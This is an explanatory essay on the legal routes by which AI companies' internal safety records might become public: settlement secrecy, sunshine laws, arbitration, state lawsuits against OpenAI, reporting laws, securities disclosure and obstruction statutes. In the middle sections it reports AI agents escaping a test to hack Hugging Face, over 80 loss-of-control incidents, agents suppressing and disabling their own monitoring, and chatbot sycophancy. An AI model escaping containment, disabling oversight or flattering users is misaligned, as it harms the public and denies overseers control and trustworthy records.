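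This is a good argument for secrecy while lawyers are gathering evidence. It is weaker once the case is over, especially for safety documents that contain no personal information. Trade secrets need longer protection, and some AI companies' test reports could help criminals by explaining how to get weapons instructions out of a model. But a judge can black out the method and release the rest, including any record of an executive deciding to launch before the tests were finished.

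Defenders of confidentiality also argue that it leads to more settlements, which save everyone time and money. In a hypothetical case, a plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The plaintiff should accept anything above $4 million, and the company should pay up to $6 million. If exhibits made public at trial would cost the company another $20 million in later lawsuits, it should pay up to $26 million for a settlement that keeps them hidden.

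Secrecy greatly widens the range of sums that both sides would accept, but in this example they would settle without it. If the law made the exhibits public whether or not the case settled, the company would still pay up to $6 million, because both sides would still save the cost of a trial. The plaintiff might get less, but other injured people would learn that they had a claim. Part of what the company pays in a secret settlement therefore comes from what it saves by not compensating those people.

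The example also shows why companies prefer to settle early. Once a lawyer has filed the exhibits openly, the company can no longer avoid the $20 million loss, so its best offer falls back to $6 million.

Some plaintiffs want secrecy more than the defendant does, because they want to protect their privacy. The parents of a teenager who confided in a chatbot before dying might not sue if everyone could read the conversations. A law that protected those conversations but made the company's safety documents public would suit such a family better than complete secrecy or complete openness.

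There is little good evidence on whether limits on secrecy stop people from settling. Since 2002, the federal court in South Carolina has refused to seal settlement agreements filed with it. Judge Joseph Anderson, who promoted the rule, later said it had not led to more trials. But parties there can avoid the rule by not filing the agreement, so his experience doesn't show what a ban that also covered unfiled agreements would do.

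### Would sunshine laws cover a dangerous AI model?

Some states have gone further with "sunshine" laws, which limit secrecy about dangers to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act (1990) forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard, or information that would help people protect themselves from one. It also voids private agreements to the extent that they conceal such a hazard, and lets news organisations challenge them. The definition of a hazard covers products and procedures, so it could probably include an AI model. But the hazard must be one that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Trade secrets unrelated to the hazard stay protected.

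Texas's Rule 76a, also from 1990, presumes that court records are open. Its definition of court records includes unfiled settlement agreements and discovery material if they concern matters with a "probable adverse effect" on public health or safety. It excludes unfiled discovery from lawsuits that a company brought to protect its trade secrets, as well as the amount of any settlement.

California's best-known law on secret settlements, section 1001 of its Code of Civil Procedure, mainly prevents parties from hiding the facts of sexual assault, harassment and discrimination. A 2022 bill, SB 1149, would have added defective products and environmental hazards, but it did not pass.

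The table applies these laws to three invented documents that an AI company might want a settlement to hide.

| Law | Records of users whom a chatbot in use has already injured | Tests suggesting that a model could help build a weapon, with nobody hurt | A memo urging an early launch to beat a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's act | Probably covered | Probably not, because the model has not injured anyone | Not unless it also describes a hazard |
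| Texas's Rule 76a | Probably covered | Arguable, because the danger must be "probable" | Not unless it also concerns a danger |
| California's section 1001 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second column shows the worst gap for AI. A company might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent, which is alarming if thousands of people could die but is hardly "probable". Florida's law would require someone to be hurt first. A definition closer to SB 53's, which covers foreseeable dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, would suit these cases better. It would still not cover the memo about the rival, for the same reason that whistleblower law doesn't.

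These laws also don't reach most of the major AI lawsuits, which are in federal court. Texas's rule governs only state courts, so it did not apply to Pittman, a federal judge in Texas. Members of Congress have proposed a federal sunshine law several times since the 1990s, but none has passed.

### Arbitration hides more

In arbitration, the parties present their dispute to a private decision-maker they have agreed to use, normally behind closed doors. There is no court file that a journalist could ask a judge to unseal. The parties also tend to exchange fewer documents than they would in court, so even the opposing lawyers may never read the message that explains a lab's decision.

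The outcome of an arbitration can reach a court if one side asks a judge to confirm or overturn it. That side may attach the arbitrator's written decision, which then becomes a court filing like any other, but the decision may summarise the evidence in a few pages. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data about many consumer and employment cases, such as the company's name, the result and the amount awarded. A researcher could use this data to see how often an AI company loses to its employees, but not to find out what its managers wrote to them.

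When an employee settles a lawsuit, the complaint remains on the court record. Kim's complaint alone made public what Ba allegedly said about safety. If Kim had been bound to arbitrate, he would have made those allegations in a private document, and xAI could have settled before anyone else knew about them.

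## Whether state investigations, reporting laws and stock listings will force disclosure

An arbitration agreement binds only the people who accept it, so it can't stop a state from suing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

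California claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. To decide that, a court may have to examine what OpenAI's managers knew about the safeguards and why they went ahead with the tests. Musk's trial, by contrast, concerned promises about a charity, and the Texas case concerns a place on the iPhone.

### What California asked for and what it received

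Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the inquiry only generally, as covering cybersecurity incidents and risks. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the announcement set no deadline and listed no particular documents.

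In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing the state's request for detailed information about every incident the company knew of. He says OpenAI handed over some publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, OpenAI had not given the state any internal messages.

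OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to The Vanguard USA, he also listed steps OpenAI had taken, including publishing a technical report and a separate independent report, and notifying the affected organisations. His statements could all be true even if the state's description of the documents is right, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold its internal messages.

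OpenAI may also have needed more time. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. Infobae reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that this could take months. That would explain why OpenAI could not describe every incident by mid-November. It explains the missing internal messages less well, because lawyers can search a dozen managers' email much faster.

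The state did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned the number because Bonta put it in his complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number doesn't show what managers said to one another as the incidents continued.

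### What the lawsuit could reach

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. His lawyers can hardly prove that without reading what people at OpenAI wrote to each other.

Several of the more specific allegations also depend on internal records. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI ignored a sign if, for example, an engineer reported an escaped agent and her manager told her to carry on, but missed it if nobody opened the alert. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers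 rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. So it is quite possible that no human saw some of the warnings.

The state also says OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. This may be justified, since testers need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. Messages between the people who approved the tests could show whether this was their reason and whether anyone proposed a safer way to test. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. Somebody may have decided to start testing before the monitoring was ready, or may have believed it was ready.

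The state alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, which weakens any objection that the company's motives are irrelevant. OpenAI could raise that objection because, under California law, a statement can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive. According to IBTimes UK, the state also argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so OpenAI will probably want to explain why the tests were worth running. If it relies on those reasons, the state can ask for the messages that would confirm or contradict them.

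The case is in a California state court, where the rules allow more discovery than the federal rules do. Parties can seek anything relevant to the subject matter of the case, which is roughly the test federal courts used until 2015. Plaintiffs also don't automatically have to wait for a court to reject the defendant's request for dismissal, although a judge can postpone discovery. An early dismissal would end discovery, but the attorney general could still ask a judge to enforce his subpoena.

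Some of the most useful messages may be very recent. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. The subpoena arrived on the second-to-last day of the pause. OpenAI's managers therefore knew the state was investigating them when they discussed whether to resume training, and they had a clear duty to preserve what they wrote, but also good reason to write carefully.

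The records of what the agents did may have gaps that no manager intended. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Even an agent's log is much less reliable if the agent could turn off its own monitoring.

A judge will probably decide the case without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The two judges who heard Google cases without juries declined to penalise the company for deleted chats, so a gap in OpenAI's records might be less risky for it here than in an injury case. The exhibits could still become public at trial.

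The state may also settle. It seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Given that uncertainty, both sides might prefer an agreement that changes how OpenAI tests its models. A judge usually has to sign such an agreement, so its terms would normally be public, but most of the evidence would stay with the state's lawyers.

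Current employees could supply some of the information that the subpoena did not produce. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. California's whistleblower laws would protect many of those who come forward.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names Sam Altman personally as a defendant. In its announcement, the office accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. To prove that, its lawyers need the warnings and the replies to them, and the replies will probably be harder to find.

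Florida also has a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which began after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman at Florida State University. This could make testimony in the civil case less informative, since an executive who fears prosecution may refuse to answer questions. A company has no right against self-incrimination and must still hand over its documents.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press reports. The states allege that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to harm themselves or others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting.

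A larger group of states is still investigating. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the states want records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's "sycophancy", its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). These requests are relevant to frontier development because a company has to decide how agreeable a model should be before releasing it. If a product manager argued that a less flattering model would lose users, her message would be internal reasoning about a release.

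Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official has confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Singh adds that Iowa leads a group of 15 state attorneys general seeking information about the Hugging Face hack. One of them, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), sent OpenAI a subpoena in August that defines "OpenAI" to include several related companies, so OpenAI can't easily answer for only one company.

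Days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further development, arguing that the companies can't control what they build, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits may struggle to show an injury that entitles them to sue. If they can show one, they could ask several companies the same questions about the risks and compare the answers.

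A class action filed in September makes almost the opposite complaint, that companies agreed to slow AI down. Companies that delay their models at the same time may have decided independently rather than conspired, so a defendant would want to produce its own messages about safety to prove that it had its own reasons for waiting. It would probably choose the most principled messages, and the plaintiffs would look for any that mentioned a rival's plans.

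These cases require companies to keep quite different messages.

| Action | Stage in November 2026 | Messages the companies should be keeping |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed November 16, with no ruling yet | Testing, safeguards, monitoring and the 80 incidents |
| Florida's and other states' suits against OpenAI | Florida filed first, on June 1 | ChatGPT's risks to users, and warnings from staff |
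| 42-state investigation of OpenAI | Subpoena issued in June | Engagement, advertising, health data and sycophancy |
| Inquiry by 15 states | Alabama's subpoena issued in August | The Hugging Face hack |
| FTC inquiry into several labs | Confirmed September 30 | Possible dangers to consumers |
| Nonprofits' suit against several labs | Filed in November | Whether the companies can control their models |
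| Class action over a slowdown | Filed in September | Contacts with rivals, and reasons for any delay |

OpenAI's overlapping duties would now cover nearly all messages about testing or releasing a model. Anthropic faces less litigation of this kind, but it can't claim to be surprised by an investigation, because Bonta said publicly in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

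### What SB 53 makes companies write down

Subpoenas and lawsuits mostly reach records that a company has already made, while reporting laws can make it create new ones. California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

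The law thus requires a company to publish a reason, but the company chooses which one. It might write that it dropped a test "to reflect current industry practice", even though its managers had complained to each other that the test was delaying a launch.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Readers can learn what the company says it found, but not necessarily who objected to the release or why the company released the model when it did.

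Two other kinds of document go to California's Office of Emergency Services. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, which the developer must send every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries matter because companies use their newest models before the public can. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

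The second kind is an incident report. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies, and say whether it involved internal use. The company doesn't have to explain why it ran the test that caused the incident.

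OpenAI may not have had to report many of its 80 cases, because SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it hurts someone, and a hacked database normally hurts nobody. Bonta's investigation therefore revealed a figure that the reporting law might not have.

The public can't obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a records request. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting rules, and if he sued, some of the reports might become exhibits.

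Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. A plaintiff who sued in 2030 could still demand a passage that a company had redacted in 2026. But many of the messages in the Musk trial took more than five years to become public. The rule also covers only the redacted text, not the messages in which staff discussed what to redact.

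### Audits, New York's law and Europe's questions

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The short deadline may make reports franker, because lawyers have less time to polish them, but also less accurate, because a company might not understand within three days what its agents did. The best evidence would come from comparing the first report with any later corrections.

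Illinois adds independent audits. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework can ask to see records that no outsider would otherwise read, and can question the people who kept them. If the framework requires a committee to approve each release, for example, the auditor would want the committee's minutes. If the minutes recorded only "approved", the auditor could ask what the members had discussed. Who else learned the answer would depend on what the auditor put in the report and who received it.

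The European Union comes closest to demanding a company's actual reasons. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over information, and can fine them if they refuse or give misleading answers. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, developers write a report on each of the riskiest models, justifying their acceptance of the remaining risk and describing how they decided to proceed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to that chapter in 2025, while Meta declined to sign the code.

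Officials who read such a report would learn the company's stated reasons, though not necessarily the ones its executives gave each other. The Commission must generally keep trade secrets and other confidential material private, so the public would see a summary at most.

| Document | Reasons or only results? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Procedures, plus an official reason for any major change | The public, with redactions |
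| California release report | Mostly results | The public, with redactions |
| California incident report | What happened, and why it qualifies | State officials |
| California summary of internal-use risks | The company's conclusions | State officials |
| New York incident report | Mostly what happened | State officials |
| Illinois audit | Whether the company followed its rules | The auditor sees the most |
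| EU model report | The official reasons for proceeding | EU officials, with perhaps a public summary |

### What a stock listing adds

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their business and its risks. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration document to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on June 8, 2026, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney. A company that files confidentially must make the document public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

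The newsletter argues that OpenAI will have to disclose the Florida proceedings and the 42-state subpoena. The SEC's rules require a company to describe material lawsuits, including those it knows a government is planning. Investors would learn that a state was investigating, for example, how ChatGPT treats children, but they probably wouldn't learn what OpenAI's staff had said about it.

The section on risks might likewise warn that a company's agents "could act in unintended ways" without mentioning any argument over a particular release. However, SEC staff often ask a company to explain or support its wording, and they eventually publish their letters and the company's replies. These can show why the company described a risk as it did, although the company can ask the SEC to keep sensitive parts confidential.

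Shareholder lawsuits can push companies to disclose more. *In re Alphabet* (2021) began with a software bug that had exposed the private data of users of Google+, a social network. Staff wrote an internal memo warning Google's leaders that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. The Wall Street Journal reported on the memo in 2018, and shareholders sued. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived much of it, partly because a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. By the same reasoning, an AI company that knew its agents had escaped would risk misleading investors if it told them only that this "might" happen.

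Google's parent company settled the case before trial in 2024 for $350 million. The case would have been much weaker without the leaked memo. A 1995 federal law normally halts discovery in shareholder suits until the judge has rejected the company's request for dismissal. To survive that request, shareholders who claim fraud need specific facts suggesting that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it. They have to get those facts from other sources, such as former employees, journalists or exhibits in other cases. Shareholders who bought in the original offering can often sue without proving intent, but they usually have to wait for discovery too.

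Once the suit begins, the same law requires the company to keep relevant records as if its opponent had already requested them, and a judge can penalize deliberate violations. A shareholder suit could therefore preserve messages about a release for a year or more before anyone outside the company was allowed to read them.

### When deleting a message is a crime

In 2001, employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about their client Enron as an SEC inquiry approached. Congress responded in 2002 by making it a crime to knowingly destroy, conceal or falsify a record, intending to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's authority. The maximum sentence under this law, section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, is 20 years in prison.

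The law also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so the investigation need not have begun. An executive who deleted a Signal conversation in August because she expected the FTC to investigate could be guilty, even though the inquiry didn't become public until the end of September. She would not be guilty under this section if an ordinary timer had deleted the conversation before she thought about any investigation.

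Section 1519 protects federal investigations, so it would not normally apply to records destroyed only to frustrate California's subpoena. Under California law, destroying evidence that is about to be produced in an investigation or trial is only a misdemeanour. The FTC's inquiry therefore greatly increases the personal risk of deleting messages about rogue agents, even if the agency never publishes what it collects.

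The risk of prison affects individuals' decisions more than companies'. Even if deleting its chats would save a company money on average, the executive who deletes them could go to prison herself, so she may well refuse. But she may also think the risk is small, because prosecutors have to prove her intent beyond reasonable doubt, a harder standard than a judge applies in a civil case.

Like the civil rules, section 1519 does not punish people for never writing a message, but it does punish them for making false entries in records. Managers who wrote minutes for a safety meeting that never happened, because they expected an investigation, could face the same sentence as for shredding real minutes.

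### Will records written for regulators say less?

An engineer drafting a report on a launch might write, "We skipped 20 of the 80 tests because the date was fixed." A lawyer who knows that a state can sue over a misleading statement might change this to "Testing was proportionate to the risks identified." The lawyer's version is harder to disprove, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The engineer's draft may still exist, but if she sent it to the lawyer for legal advice, the company can probably claim privilege over it.

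Penalties for false statements make vague disclosures more likely, because a vague sentence is rarely false. They may also discourage lies, which is why legislators include them. A regulator could limit the vagueness by asking narrower questions, such as how many planned tests a company had not finished by launch and who approved the release. The company could still refuse to answer or lie, but it would be harder for it to give a vague answer.

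Some companies challenge disclosure rules in court instead of drafting around them. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This objection has some force because competitors can read public disclosures. It is much weaker against reports that only officials may read, such as California's most sensitive safety documents.

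Even a bland document can be useful later because it commits the company to one account on a known date. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing. Without those assurances, Bonta could still have claimed a public nuisance, but he would have found it much harder to argue that OpenAI misled anyone. Once a plaintiff alleges that an official account was false, the internal messages behind it become relevant, including those the lawyers left out.

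Company lawyers can read Bonta's complaint too, which gives them another reason to keep the next safety framework as vague as SB 53 allows.
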